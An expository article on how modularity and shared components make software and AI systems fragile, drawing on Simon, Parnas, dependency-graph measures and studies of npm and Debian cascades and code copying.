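# Modularity and shared components as sources of fragility in large AI systems

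## Modules, shared components and what fragility means

A module is a group of parts that interact more with one another than with the rest of the system, and modularity is the degree to which a system divides into modules. A car's gearbox is a module, and so is the code in a web browser that draws pages on the screen. Builders save effort by reusing an existing part instead of making a new one. A part that several otherwise separate parts rely on is a shared component. In artificial intelligence, a shared component may be a software library, a company that rents out computing power, or a pretrained model, which one developer trains on broad data and many others adapt or call.

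Reusing components makes a system more fragile. A system is robust to a disturbance if it keeps working under it, and fragile if it does not. The same system can be robust to one kind of disturbance and fragile to another, so calling it robust or fragile means little without specifying the disturbance.

### Two watchmakers and a heated building

Much of the thinking about modules goes back to Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) asks why complex systems in nature and society so often consist of parts within parts. In its parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 pieces each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 small assemblies per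 watch, but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

If the chance of an interruption is 0.01 for each piece added, Tempus completes a watch in about 44 attempts per million (0.99 to the power 1,000), while Hora completes a subassembly in about nine attempts out of ten (0.99 to the power 10). Tempus loses about 100 pieces of work per interruption and Hora about five. Simon multiplied the ratios, 1/111 × 100/5 × 20,000, and found that Tempus needs roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. This figure is rough, and counting every piece that either man puts in place, including those in Hora's successful attempts, brings it closer to 2,000. Simon concluded only that complex forms arise much faster where stable intermediate forms exist, and did not intend the number as a serious estimate for biological evolution.

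The parable is about assembly, though. Once the watches are finished, a broken gear can stop Hora's as easily as Tempus's. Simon's other idea, near-decomposability, is more useful for understanding how a disturbance travels through a running system. He explained it with a building. The outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles hardly insulate at all. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within a room are at the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

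Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference between them. If these rates are written as a table with the cubicles grouped by room, the large numbers all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every number outside the blocks is at most some small value $\varepsilon$. In a system of this form, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building.

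Such a boundary therefore slows a disturbance without stopping it, which helps if somebody can repair the fault in the meantime. It also works only where the links between modules are weak. Simon had to modify his theory to account for household consumption. Most industries in an economy trade heavily with only a few others, but consumption is in effect a shared component, with strong links to nearly all of them.

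### What programmers expect from modules

Software engineers wanted modules for a slightly different reason, so that they could change one without touching the others. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, listed three expected benefits. Development would take less time because separate groups could work with little need to talk. The system would be more flexible because engineers could drastically change one module without changing the others. It would also be easier to understand because a person could study it one module at a time.

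He then showed that the benefits depend on how the program is divided. His example was a small indexing program that stores lines of text, rotates the words in each line, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. In one design, each processing step is a module, and all the modules read the stored text directly. If the programmer later decides to pack the characters into memory differently, every module has to change. In the other design, the same decision affects only a line-storage module, because the other modules get characters from it through a few fixed functions. Parnas called this principle information hiding.

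By Parnas's own description, however, the system uses the line-storage module in almost every action. Hiding that module's workings protects the other modules if the storage format changes, but not if the module stops working or returns the wrong characters.

Jackson argues in *modularity & dependences* (2013), a set of lecture slides for a software course at MIT, that a modular design localises changes but may not contain failures. It may even make failures harder to contain, because modularity encourages sharing. Jackson's example is a 2008 press report that the Boeing Dreamliner's electronics, as then configured, put passenger entertainment on the same computer network as flight control, though the two serve unrelated purposes.

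### Dependency graphs, hubs and cascades

To find such connections, engineers draw a dependency graph, a map of the system with an arrow from each part to every part it needs. They can follow the arrows forwards from a part to find everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, and backwards to find everything that might break if that part fails or changes.

Published studies differ on which way the arrows point. Myers (2003), in *Software systems as complex networks*, uses the convention adopted here. Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela (2020), in *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network*, study an operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of packages. They reverse the arrows to follow the flow of information from the package used to the package using it, because they compare the software network with gene networks, which biologists draw that way. A reader who misses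 the difference will mistake the most heavily used packages for the most dependent ones.

A hub is a part that very many others depend on, directly or through intermediaries. In a diagram where arrows point to the part being used, a hub that others use directly has many incoming arrows. Myers counted links in six open-source programs and found that parts with very many incoming arrows are more common than parts with very many outgoing ones. This is roughly what we would expect if programmers write a basic function once and call it from many places.

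A cascade occurs when a part fails and disables the parts that need it, and those disable others in turn. A sample graph in Myers's paper has four pieces of code: B needs A, C needs A and B, and D needs A and C. If A fails, all the others fail. If B fails, C fails and then D, although D never uses B directly. If D fails, no other piece is affected.

Villegas and colleagues apply the same rule to Debian. They remove one package at random, then every package that depends on it, and continue until no remaining package depends on a removed one. The rule treats every dependency as absolute, but real ones are often less strict. A package that needs a web browser may accept either of two. The researchers choose one at random and average over many such choices, which leaves out the obvious repair of switching to the other browser.

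### A score for modularity

Dependency graphs show who relies on whom. Comparing whole systems takes a number, and the usual one is the modularity score $Q$, which Newman (2006), in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, derives from a simple thought. Few links between groups is weak evidence of modules, since groups can have few links between them by chance. Good evidence is fewer links between groups, and so more inside them, than chance would produce. For a network without arrows,

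$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{g_i = g_j}\bigl(A_{ij} - E_{ij}\bigr), \qquad \text{where } E_{ij} = \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of links in the network. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if parts $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. $k_i$ is the number of links part $i$ has, and $g_i$ is its assigned group. The condition $g_i = g_j$ limits the sum to pairs within the same group. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so the formula uses $2m$ rather than $m$.

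$E_{ij}$ is the expected number of links between $i$ and $j$ under random wiring. The network has $2m$ link ends, and $k_j$ of them belong to $j$, so each of the $k_i$ links leaving $i$ has a chance of about $k_j/2m$ of landing on $j$. This comparison keeps each part's number of links and randomizes only where they lead. Newman rejected the simpler assumption that all pairs are equally likely to be linked, because in real networks a few parts have far more links than the rest, which that kind of random wiring does not produce.

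*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to compute by hand, in which $Q$ is the sum, over all groups, of the share of links that fall inside the group minus the square of the share of link ends that belong to it. In a system of six parts split into two groups of three, suppose every part is linked to the other two in its group, and each group has its own helper linked to all three members. All twelve links fall inside a group, and each group holds half the link ends, so $Q$ is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If a single helper serves all six parts instead, there are still twelve links, but three of them cross between groups whichever group the helper joins. The best division puts the helper in one of the two groups and gives a $Q$ of 0.75 − 0.53, or about 0.22, so sharing one helper more than halves the system's modularity.

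The modularity score has a version for dependency graphs that accounts for the direction of links. Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, replace the expected number of links with $k_i^{\text{in}} k_j^{\text{out}}/m$, the incoming links of one part times the outgoing links of the other, divided by the total number of links, and put $1/m$ in front of the sum. A link then counts for more if it goes from a part with few outgoing links to one with few incoming links. They tested this on an artificial network of 32 nodes whose two groups differed only in the direction of the links between them. They could not find the groups with the ordinary score, but with the directed one they misplaced only one node. The directed score stays the same if every link is reversed, so this number, at least, is comparable between studies that draw their arrows in opposite directions.

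$Q$ describes wiring. It contains nothing about how often parts fail, or about whether a link carries failure at all.

### Failure, attack and change

Components can fail their users for different reasons, and engineering terms cover several of them at once. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) puts accidental and malicious threats into one scheme of faults, errors and failures. When studying shared components, it is useful to distinguish three cases.

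A random failure is equally likely to hit any part, whatever its position in the system. In a system of 1,000 parts where 999 depend on a single hub and nothing else, a random failure hits the hub once in a thousand times. The average loss is just under two parts, so the system looks very robust by this measure.

An attacker can choose the target, and in the same system a single attack on the hub disables all 1,000 parts. An attacker may instead leave the hub running and use it to reach its users, as in the compromises of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. Nothing stops working in that case, so a count of failed parts would show no damage.

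In the remaining case, a maintainer improves a part and the new version works as intended, but programs that relied on the old behaviour break. Jackson's example is an old application that fails on a new release of an operating system. Myers describes the same problem inside a single badly structured program, where changing one feature forces updates to many files, and those updates force others. This risk depends on how often people change a part as well as on how many others use it, so a hub that nobody has changed for ten years may be quite safe from this kind of failure and still be an excellent target for an attacker.

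### One helper or three

A small example shows how sharing a component affects the odds of failure. A product has three features, and each needs a helper that fails with probability 0.1. The designer can build three helpers that fail independently, or one that all three features use.

| Features lost | Three separate helpers | One shared helper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Exactly one | 0.243 | 0 |
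| Exactly two | 0.027 | 0 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.1 |

If three features each have their own helper, and each helper fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance of losing at least one feature is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and the chance of losing all three is 0.1³ = 0.001. If the features share one helper with the same failure probability, both chances are 0.1. The expected number of lost features is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 in either design, so sharing makes the failures coincide without increasing their average number.

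Sharing one helper among the three features can be better or worse than giving each its own, depending on whether the product needs all three or only one. If it needs all three, the shared helper is better, because everything works 90 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent. If the features are backups for one another, sharing makes losing all three a hundred times more likely. Parts with many users tend to get more testing, which could make a shared helper more reliable, but it would have to fail only once in a thousand times to match the separate helpers on total loss.

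The left-hand column also depends heavily on the parts failing independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together because they share something that failed, and three helpers on one power supply can fail this way. Three copies of the same code are not much safer. Copying differs from sharing because a later change to one copy does not reach the others, but a bug that was in the code before it was copied is in every copy.

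### Where AI systems share parts

AI systems share parts at several levels, and what counts as a part depends on the level. At the lowest level, the parts are features, which are patterns of activity inside a trained neural network that several tasks may depend on. Nobody declares these dependencies, so researchers have to infer them, often by ablation, which means switching off a piece of the network to see what stops working.

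Above that are the pretrained weights, the numbers that training produces. Many products start from the same weights and adapt them by fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose. A company that downloads and fine-tunes the weights has its own copy, which inherits the original's flaws but doesn't change when the developer releases a new version. A company that calls the model over the internet shares it with the developer's other customers, and may receive the developer's changes as soon as they go live.

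Serving software consists of the ordinary libraries and programs that load a model, pass requests to it and return the answers. The methods of software engineering apply directly to it, and its dependency graph is comparatively easy to draw because files list each program's requirements.

The last level consists of suppliers, such as model developers, cloud companies and chip makers. Here the parts are whole organisations, and the links between them are contracts, many of them private. When many decision-makers rely on the same model or closely related ones, the result is a monoculture. Two banks that have no dealings with each other may turn down the same applicant because both bought their scoring from the same developer.

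## How failures spread through heavily used components

A dependency graph shows which programs a fault could reach, but the fault reaches a program only if every link on the way passes it on. Suppose program A needs library B, B needs library C, and the maintainer of C publishes a faulty version. B fails only if it installs the new version, runs the faulty code and doesn't catch the error. A fails only if B then passes the error on. If every link passes on a fault half the time, independently of the others, a program three links away fails one time in eight. Even so, a fault in a component with 100,000 dependent programs at that distance would bring down an average of 12,500 of them.

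### From a package to its users

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) describes how new versions travel through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages of reusable code. A package's configuration file lists each package it needs, with either one exact version or a range of acceptable ones. If it gives a range, two people who install the same package on different days may get different versions of the packages it depends on, so a faulty release can reach users who have changed nothing. Programmers can prevent this with a lock file, which sets the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, but the file also keeps out repairs until somebody regenerates it.

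An ordinary bug in a new version harms only programs that run the faulty lines. A malicious package can do harm as soon as it is installed, because npm runs its installation script with the user's permissions. In July 2018 an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish a version of eslint-scope, a popular package, that tried to send local files to a remote server. The loss of a package can also cause failures. When left-pad, a tiny utility, disappeared from npm in March 2016, a large percentage of all packages became unavailable because they depended on it directly or indirectly.

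### Why a few parts collect most of the users

Some inequality is inevitable because basic functions have so many uses, and popularity adds to it. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, use a simple model in which a network grows by one node at a time. Each new node links to $m$ existing nodes, and the chance that it picks a particular one is proportional to the number of links that node already has. A node with twenty links is therefore ten times as likely to get the next one as a node with two. In a large network grown this way, the share of nodes with $k$ links is

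$$P(k) = \frac{2m^2}{k^3},$$

so nodes with ten times as many links are a thousand times rarer. That is rare, but far less rare than under random wiring, where nodes with many times the average number of links hardly ever occur. Networks whose link counts follow a power of $k$ like this are called scale-free. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* gives a reason why web pages might grow in this way: authors tend to link to popular pages because those are easier to find. Programmers looking for a library probably do much the same.

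In the three object-oriented programs that Myers measured, the exponent was about 2 for incoming links and about 3 for outgoing ones. This means that parts used by ten times as many others were about a hundred times rarer, and parts that used ten times as many others were about a thousand times rarer. These exponents call for caution because he fitted them over short ranges. Sosa, Mihm and Browning (2011), in *Degree Distribution and Quality in Complex Engineered Systems*, also found that about 90 per cent of the 105 releases of open-source Java programs they tested did not follow a pure power law. In all of them, however, a few parts were far more connected than the rest, which is all that the arguments below require.

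Indirect use increases the concentration. When a popular package depends on a small one, everyone who uses the popular package also depends on the small one, whether or not they know it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the average npm package depended directly on 1.3 others in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018. Including indirect dependencies, the 2018 average was about 80.

### Random failures and attacks on hubs

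Albert and colleagues compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One was wired at random, so most nodes had about four links, and the other was scale-free. They removed nodes either at random, to imitate failures, or in order from the most connected to the least, to imitate an attack. They then measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes and the size of the largest connected piece.

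The method of removal made no substantial difference in the randomly wired network. Paths lengthened steadily, and the network fell into small fragments once about 28 per cent of the nodes had gone. In the scale-free network, randomly removing 5 per cent of the nodes left the average path length unchanged, since most nodes have few links and few paths run through them. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled the average path length, and the network broke up once about 18 per cent had been removed in this way. Under random removal, it shed nodes one by one and showed no sign of breaking up until an unrealistically high failure rate of around 75 per cent.

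They repeated the test on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing a random 2.5 per cent of the nodes had no effect on path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it. When about 3 per cent of the best-connected nodes were removed, the network broke into disconnected pieces.

These results are about communication networks, where messages can take another route when a node fails. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, counts a network as robust if most of its nodes remain in one connected cluster after removals, but notes that real robustness almost always involves dynamics too. A program usually cannot work around a missing library, so losing one can start a cascade like those that Villegas and colleagues simulated in Debian. Losing a hub is therefore dangerous in software too, and probably more so. Software keeps only part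 of the tolerance of random failure, because a failed component also disables the components that depend on it.

### Propagation cost

How many users it takes with it, on average, is what propagation cost measures. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin introduced the measure in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), and Geipel (2012), in *Modularity, Dependence and Change*, describes it as a way of inferring how far a change in any single element could change others. In a system of $N$ parts there are $N^2$ ordered pairs, including each part paired with itself. Propagation cost is the share of those pairs in which a change to the first part can reach the second, directly or through intermediaries. If $r_i$ is the number of other parts that depend on part $i$, directly or indirectly, and $\bar r$ is the average of these numbers, then

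$$\text{propagation cost} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 + r_i) = \frac{1+\bar r}{N}.$$

Multiplying the result by $N$ gives the average number of parts that a change to a randomly chosen part can affect. With six parts, the pairs are easy to count by hand.

| Arrangement of six parts | Propagation cost | Average number affected | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five parts use one hub | 11/36 | 1.83 | 6 |
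| Two separate groups, each with two parts using a third | 10/36 | 1.67 | 3 |
| A chain in which each part uses the next | 21/36 | 3.5 | 6 |

In a six-part system where five parts use one hub, there are eleven pairs of a changed part and a part the change can reach: six pair a part with itself, and five pair the hub with one of its users. If the six parts instead form two groups of three, each with its own hub, there are ten pairs because each hub has only two users. The average change reaches nearly the same number of parts in both systems, but the worst change affects all six parts in the first and only three in the second. In a chain, no part has more than one direct user, but a change to the bottom part can still reach all six.

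Two systems can have the same propagation cost but different worst cases. Zimmermann and colleagues draw two graphs of six packages in which the average number of dependents is 5/6, so both have a propagation cost of 11/36. The most heavily used package has five dependents in one graph and three in the other. Propagation cost is a good guide to random faults, but the largest $r_i$ is the measure to use for an attack on the worst possible part.

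### Measurements on package registries

A few npm packages can affect far more of the registry than the average package can. In April 2018, the end of the period that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, the registry held 676,539 packages. Each of the five with the most direct and indirect dependents could affect between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20 to 25 per cent of the registry. If the average package relied on 80 others, npm's propagation cost was about 0.012 per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues also report an average of about 230 dependents per package. The two averages should be equal if they describe the same graph, because each direct or indirect dependency adds one to both totals, but even the larger figure gives a propagation cost below 0.04 per cent.

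An attacker can reach many packages without compromising one of the largest hubs. In 2018 someone persuaded the maintainer of the npm package event-stream to grant publishing rights, then added malicious code. Event-stream had 5,466 dependents, and 1,165 other packages had at least as many. The people who publish packages are shared components too. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that 20 maintainers could together reach more than half of npm. A graph of packages alone does not show this risk, because unlinked packages may have the same maintainer. Concentration also makes protection easier. The same researchers estimated that checking new releases of the top 300 packages would halve the average number of unchecked packages that a user has to trust.

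More recently, in *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of about 1.08 million packages from a list dated September 2023 and found that 21.6 per cent had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies. Of roughly 1,500 vulnerabilities, 23 accounted for half of the cases. The median time from the first vulnerable release to a fix was four years and eleven months, but about 83 per cent of vulnerabilities had a fix before they were publicly disclosed. Much of the exposure therefore probably persists because packages keep using old versions after a fixed one is available.

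Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found that up to 40 per cent of packages relied on code with a known vulnerability, but the lower figure of 21.6 per cent from Robinson and colleagues doesn't show that npm has become safer. Zimmermann and colleagues counted packages that relied on code with a publicly reported, unpatched vulnerability, whereas Robinson and colleagues looked up exact version numbers and included vulnerabilities that already had a fix. Looking up names and versions detects exposure but not whether a program ever runs the vulnerable lines, so 21.6 per cent is not an estimate of how many packages an attacker could break into.

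Software for language models has the same lopsided structure on a smaller scale. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped 13,486 such packages from npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. The five most connected packages had an average of 1,207 dependents each. A flaw in transformers, a library for loading and running language models, could directly or indirectly affect more than 1,300 packages, about a tenth of the total. Critical vulnerabilities reached an average of 142 packages at the second layer of the dependency trees and 238 at the third, so a maintainer who warned only direct users would miss many of those at risk. Hu and colleagues left out general-purpose tools, so their map may lack some of the most heavily used libraries.

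### Hubs and the number of defects

Sosa and colleagues found that programs with more hubs tend to have fewer bugs, despite the risks described so far. They studied 105 releases of 16 products from the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The components were Java classes, units of code that bundle data with the functions that work on it. In one of their tests, a class was a hub if at least 15 per cent of the other classes in the program used it. The average class was used directly by about 2 per cent of the others.

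An increase of one standard deviation, about 3.2 percentage points, in the share of hubs (classes that many others use) was associated with 67 per cent fewer reported defects. This figure is adjusted for the program's size, complexity and age, the time until the next release and many other features. Estimated defects were lowest when 9 per cent of classes were hubs, well above the sample's average of 2.3 per cent but below its maximum of 13.5 per cent. The pattern was similar for classes that use many others, such as a program's user interface.

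They attribute this partly to programmers inspecting and debugging hubs more carefully, and partly to the common platform, which means the other parts don't have to coordinate with one another directly. They also adjusted for propagation cost, which was negatively associated with defects in every model they report, though the association was not always statistically significant. This conflicts with the view that a high propagation cost is a sign of poor quality. However, the measure overlaps with several of the other features in the models, so its separate effect is hard to estimate.

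The study is observational. Comparing releases of the same product removes lasting differences between teams, but a team that becomes more careful may both reorganise its code around hubs and make fewer mistakes. More important here, the study counts defects without weighting them by severity, so a bug that stops the whole program counts the same as a misspelt label on a button. A program with three bugs in its hubs scores better than one with thirty bugs in classes that little other code uses, although the first may fail far more seriously. The number of defects can therefore fall while failures become more serious, and this measure would show only the fall.

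### How often a dependency passes on a change

Propagation cost treats every dependency as a possible path for change. Geipel used the change histories of 35 Java projects to test how often programmers' edits follow those paths. For each pair of classes linked by a dependency, he checked whether programmers had ever edited both in the same recorded change. In 32 of the projects, fewer than half of the linked pairs had ever changed together. In Eclipse, a large programming tool with more than 26,000 classes, 21.5 per cent of them had.

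Geipel concludes that more than half of all dependencies are "change neutral", and that estimates of change costs based on the full set of dependencies will fail. But his results also show that dependencies matter. Only 0.3 per cent of Eclipse class pairs with no direct link had ever changed together, while directly linked pairs were about seventy times as likely to have done so. Some of that difference is not due to propagation, since linked classes often serve the same feature and programmers may edit both when they extend it.

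Geipel also found that projects with more dependencies per class had a smaller share of changes involving several classes (correlation −0.49, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.18). He attributes this to reuse. A programmer can improve a helper shared by three classes with one edit, instead of editing a separate version in each class. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation comes from 35 projects and is not adjusted for their age, size or working habits. For example, some teams may simply record their changes in smaller pieces.

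Geipel's method detects edits that programmers record together. If someone changes a library on Monday and repairs the classes that call it on Tuesday, the method counts the edits as separate. If a library begins to return wrong answers and nobody edits the classes that call it, the history contains no joint change. The method would hardly detect the left-pad incident, because that failure spread through failed installs. Geipel's results therefore fit Parnas's expectation that information hiding would usually let programmers change the inside of a module without rewriting the code that uses it. They do not contradict the npm studies, which measure how many packages a bad release could reach.

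### A disturbance in a modular habitat

Unlike these researchers, ecologists have deliberately disturbed working systems to see how far the damage would spread. Gilarranz and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations*, kept small arthropods in networks of connected habitat patches, disturbed the population of one patch, and measured the effect inside and outside its module. The modular structure shielded the other modules, and the loss fell mainly on the disturbed patch's module. The links that hold a module together also spread damage within it, much as a failed hub in the six-part example can cause its whole group of three to fail.

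Modularity had another disadvantage. In a mathematical model of the same system, more modular networks supported a smaller total population when undisturbed, though even a small local disturbance was enough for the protection to offset this. The experiment is good evidence for Simon's point that weak links between modules limit the spread of a disturbance. It is weaker evidence about software, because a patch that loses animals can recover as others breed or move in, while a program that loses a necessary package stays broken until somebody repairs it.

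## The trade-off between reusing code and keeping modules separate

Software would have the same protection as loosely connected habitats if every module contained its own version of everything it needed. Programmers rarely build systems this way, because they would have to write and test the same code many times. They share code instead, and each shared part adds links that may cross between modules. In the earlier example of two groups of three parts, sharing one helper cut the modularity score from 0.5 to about 0.22.

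In *The reuse dilemma*, Brodwall describes how programmers go back and forth between sharing code and copying it. Two pieces of code, A and B, contain the same logic, so somebody moves it into a shared part, R. Later, A's programmers need R to work differently, but changing it may break B. After a few breakages, the organisation restricts changes to R, which delays work on A, so A's programmers make their own copy and change that. The system now has two versions of the logic again, until somebody notices and merges them.

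Brodwall thinks the restrictions are fine for mature code, such as a programming language's standard library. He advises against sharing code that is immature and does little that is new. Such code still changes often, and programmers could write it again without much effort.

### What happens to copies

Copying code into a project protects it from unwanted changes to the original, but the copy also misses later fixes. In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) sampled 0.1 per cent of the edits in a very large archive of open-source projects. They found 690,500 cases in which a project had added a file identical to an older one elsewhere, though about 29 per cent were probably coincidences or the output of code generators. Only 4.25 per cent of the cases had any record of where the file came from, and about 2 per cent had a record of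 its version. Half of the files were at least 155 days old when they were copied, though they were not necessarily out of date, since the originals may not have changed in the meantime.

The researchers also searched the whole archive for files with known security flaws and found 17,314 edits that had copied one. In 47 per cent of these cases, the project later adopted the exact repaired file. In up to 84 per cent, the project changed the flawed file in some way, but some of those changes may have been unrelated to the flaw. Where the researchers could date both the original repair and the change to the copy, the median delay was 640 days. One project, PointCloudLibrary, had copied code from the compression library zlib and kept a flaw in that code for nearly nine years.

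Some of this copying fits Brodwall's cycle. Among 3,660 edits with an identifiable purpose, 57 per cent carried changes between diverging versions of the same project. Another 23 per cent worked around an original that was broken or slow to change, or whose maintainers were unresponsive. When programmers copied in a whole outside library, they did so to work around such problems about 70 per cent of the time. Most programmers don't explain why they copy, so these percentages may not hold for copying in general.

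Projects that share a package instead of copying its code can still be slow to get fixes. Robinson and colleagues found that npm packages often keep using old versions of their dependencies after a fixed version is available. But a scanner can check the name and version of a declared dependency, and a copied file usually has neither. A widely used package can also contain copied code. GDAL, a library for geographic data, contains a copy of the image library LibTIFF. GDAL's maintainers applied a security fix to the copy within three days, but the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 projects that depend on GDAL.

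AI coding agents may be adding to the duplication. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of five programming tasks, with each task building on the last. At the second task, the agents called 84 per cent of the functions from their earlier work that they should have reused, but by the fifth they called only 69 per cent. The share of series in which an agent had reimplemented an existing function rose from 14 to 51 per cent, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The tasks came from only five Python libraries, so the figures may differ for other code.

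The agents had nearly always found and read their earlier code. One agent reused 30 per cent of its earlier functions when the instructions did not mention them, and 29 per cent when the instructions included their full source code. It reused 68 per cent when the instructions gave a short description of each function and encouraged reuse. Parnas would have expected the short description to be enough, although the encouragement may explain part of the difference.

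This duplication does little to keep modules separate. Ma and colleagues count a function as rewritten if the new code calls at least 80 per cent of the functions that the original calls. Both versions therefore depend on mostly the same lower-level code, and a fault there can break both. Human reviewers may not catch this duplication. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents submit more redundant code than people do, yet reviewers respond to it less negatively.

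### Ten releases of Debian

Debian's release history shows what happens to a large system as code reuse increases. Fortuna, Bonachela and Levin (2011), in *Evolution of a Modular Software Network*, mapped the dependencies and conflicts between packages in Debian's first ten major releases. A package conflicts with another if it cannot be installed on a computer that already has the other. Many conflicts are deliberate, because the two packages do the same job.

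| | First release | Tenth release |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 448 | 28,245 |
| Dependencies | 539 | 101,521 |
| Conflicts | 28 | 4,755 |
| Dependencies per package | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Conflicts per package | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Share of conflicts within modules | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Share of packages installable by a random process | 0.957 | 0.711 |

Most new packages joined a few large existing modules, and about 68 per cent of dependencies stayed within a module throughout. But dependencies multiplied faster than packages, so the average package's number of dependencies outside its module rose from about 0.4 to about 1.2. The share of conflicts that were between modules fell from a half to about a quarter, but the number of such conflicts rose from 14 to more than 1,200.

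To see how much the conflicts mattered, Fortuna and colleagues simulated installing packages in random order until no more could be installed. The program rejects a package if it, or anything it needs, conflicts with something already installed. Otherwise it installs the package along with everything it needs. On average, 95.7 per cent of packages could be installed this way in the first Debian release and 71.1 per cent in the tenth. A user's earlier choices therefore ruled out more of the later ones in the tenth release. The other 29 per cent of packages were not necessarily broken, and nobody wants every Debian package on one computer.

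The number of conflicts per package nearly tripled over the same period, so the decline doesn't show that modular structure was no help. To separate the effect of modularity from that of the conflicts, the researchers shuffled the dependencies at random. This broke up the modules but kept each package's number of dependencies and left every conflict in place. They then ran the installation again. In eight of the ten releases, significantly more packages could be installed from the real network than from the shuffled ones. The exceptions were releases 2.0 and 3.0.

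In one example, a computer has four of ten packages installed. A fifth can be added, but the sixth conflicts with one of the first four. The last four all need the sixth, so this one conflict rules out half of the collection. If all the packages that need the sixth are in its module, the loss stays within that module. In a shuffled network, those packages and the ones that need them could be anywhere, so the loss could spread to other modules.

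The real network's advantage was much clearer in the last three releases, at 18 to 30 standard deviations of the shuffled results, up from an average of about 1.7 in earlier releases. Results from large networks tend to vary less from one shuffle to the next, so the same gain in installable packages amounts to more standard deviations. The increase therefore doesn't mean that modules became more than ten times as useful.

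Shuffling also changes the system's layers, not just its modules. Basic libraries rarely need the applications built on them, but after a shuffle they may. When Villegas and colleagues shuffled later versions of Debian in a similar way, the average path between packages rose from fewer than four steps to almost nine. A shuffled package may therefore need more packages in total, which creates more chances for a conflict. The test is good evidence that the arrangement of Debian's dependencies helps, but some of the benefit may come from its layers rather than its modules.

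### Smaller average damage, larger cascades

Villegas and colleagues studied fourteen releases of Debian, up to 2019. They removed a package at random and measured the share of all packages that the resulting cascade disabled. On average, this share fell from release to release, except for a peak around the eighth and ninth. Reuse increased over the same period. The average number of direct dependencies per package rose from 1.5 to about 4.75, and the share of packages that no other package used fell from about 80 per cent in the first releases.

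They attribute the fall in average damage to programmers reusing code mostly within modules, which kept the damage there too. The modularity score rose from 0.5 to about 0.7 over the last six releases, but they infer the link from the two trends, and in the first ten releases about a third of dependencies crossed between modules. The average could also have fallen simply because the system was growing, since it is a share of the whole system, much like propagation cost. Losing ten packages is 2 per cent of a system of 500 and 0.02 per cent of a system of 50,000.

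Large cascades also came to make up a larger share of all cascades. The chance that a cascade disables exactly $s$ packages is roughly proportional to $s^{-\tau}$ for large $s$, and the exponent $\tau$ fell from 2 in the first release to 1.55 in the last. Cascades of 1,000 packages are a hundred times rarer than cascades of 100 when the exponent is 2, but only about 35 times rarer when it is 1.55.

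The average can fall while the distribution flattens because the system is also growing. Suppose the rule held exactly for every size from one package to the whole system. The first column of this table uses the size of the first Debian release in the study, and the second uses 50,000, a round number chosen for illustration.

| | 486 packages, exponent 2 | 50,000 packages, exponent 1.55 |
|---|---|---|
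| Average cascade | 4 packages | 118 packages |
| Average share of the system lost | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Chance of losing at least 100 packages | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Chance of losing at least 1% of the system | 13% | 2% |

In the larger system, the average cascade disables nearly 30 times as many packages but a smaller share of the total. Debian therefore became more fragile if one counts disabled packages, but less fragile if one measures how much of the system survives a random failure on average. A team that has to repair every affected package faces more work per failure and is far more likely to face a very large job.

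The average cascade size is a poor guide to any one case, because most cascades are much smaller than average and a few are much larger. *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks* reports a similar result from mathematical models of networks with up to about ten million parts. Cascade sizes often varied so widely that the average did not describe the risk, and large cascades were much more frequent than theories of infinite networks predict.

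The two Debian studies seem to disagree about whether the system got better or worse because they measure different things. Fortuna and colleagues tested whether packages can be installed together. Villegas and colleagues ignored conflicts and tested how many packages stop working when one is lost. For example, adding a second web browser that conflicts with the first makes it harder to install everything, but it does not increase the damage from losing an unrelated library.

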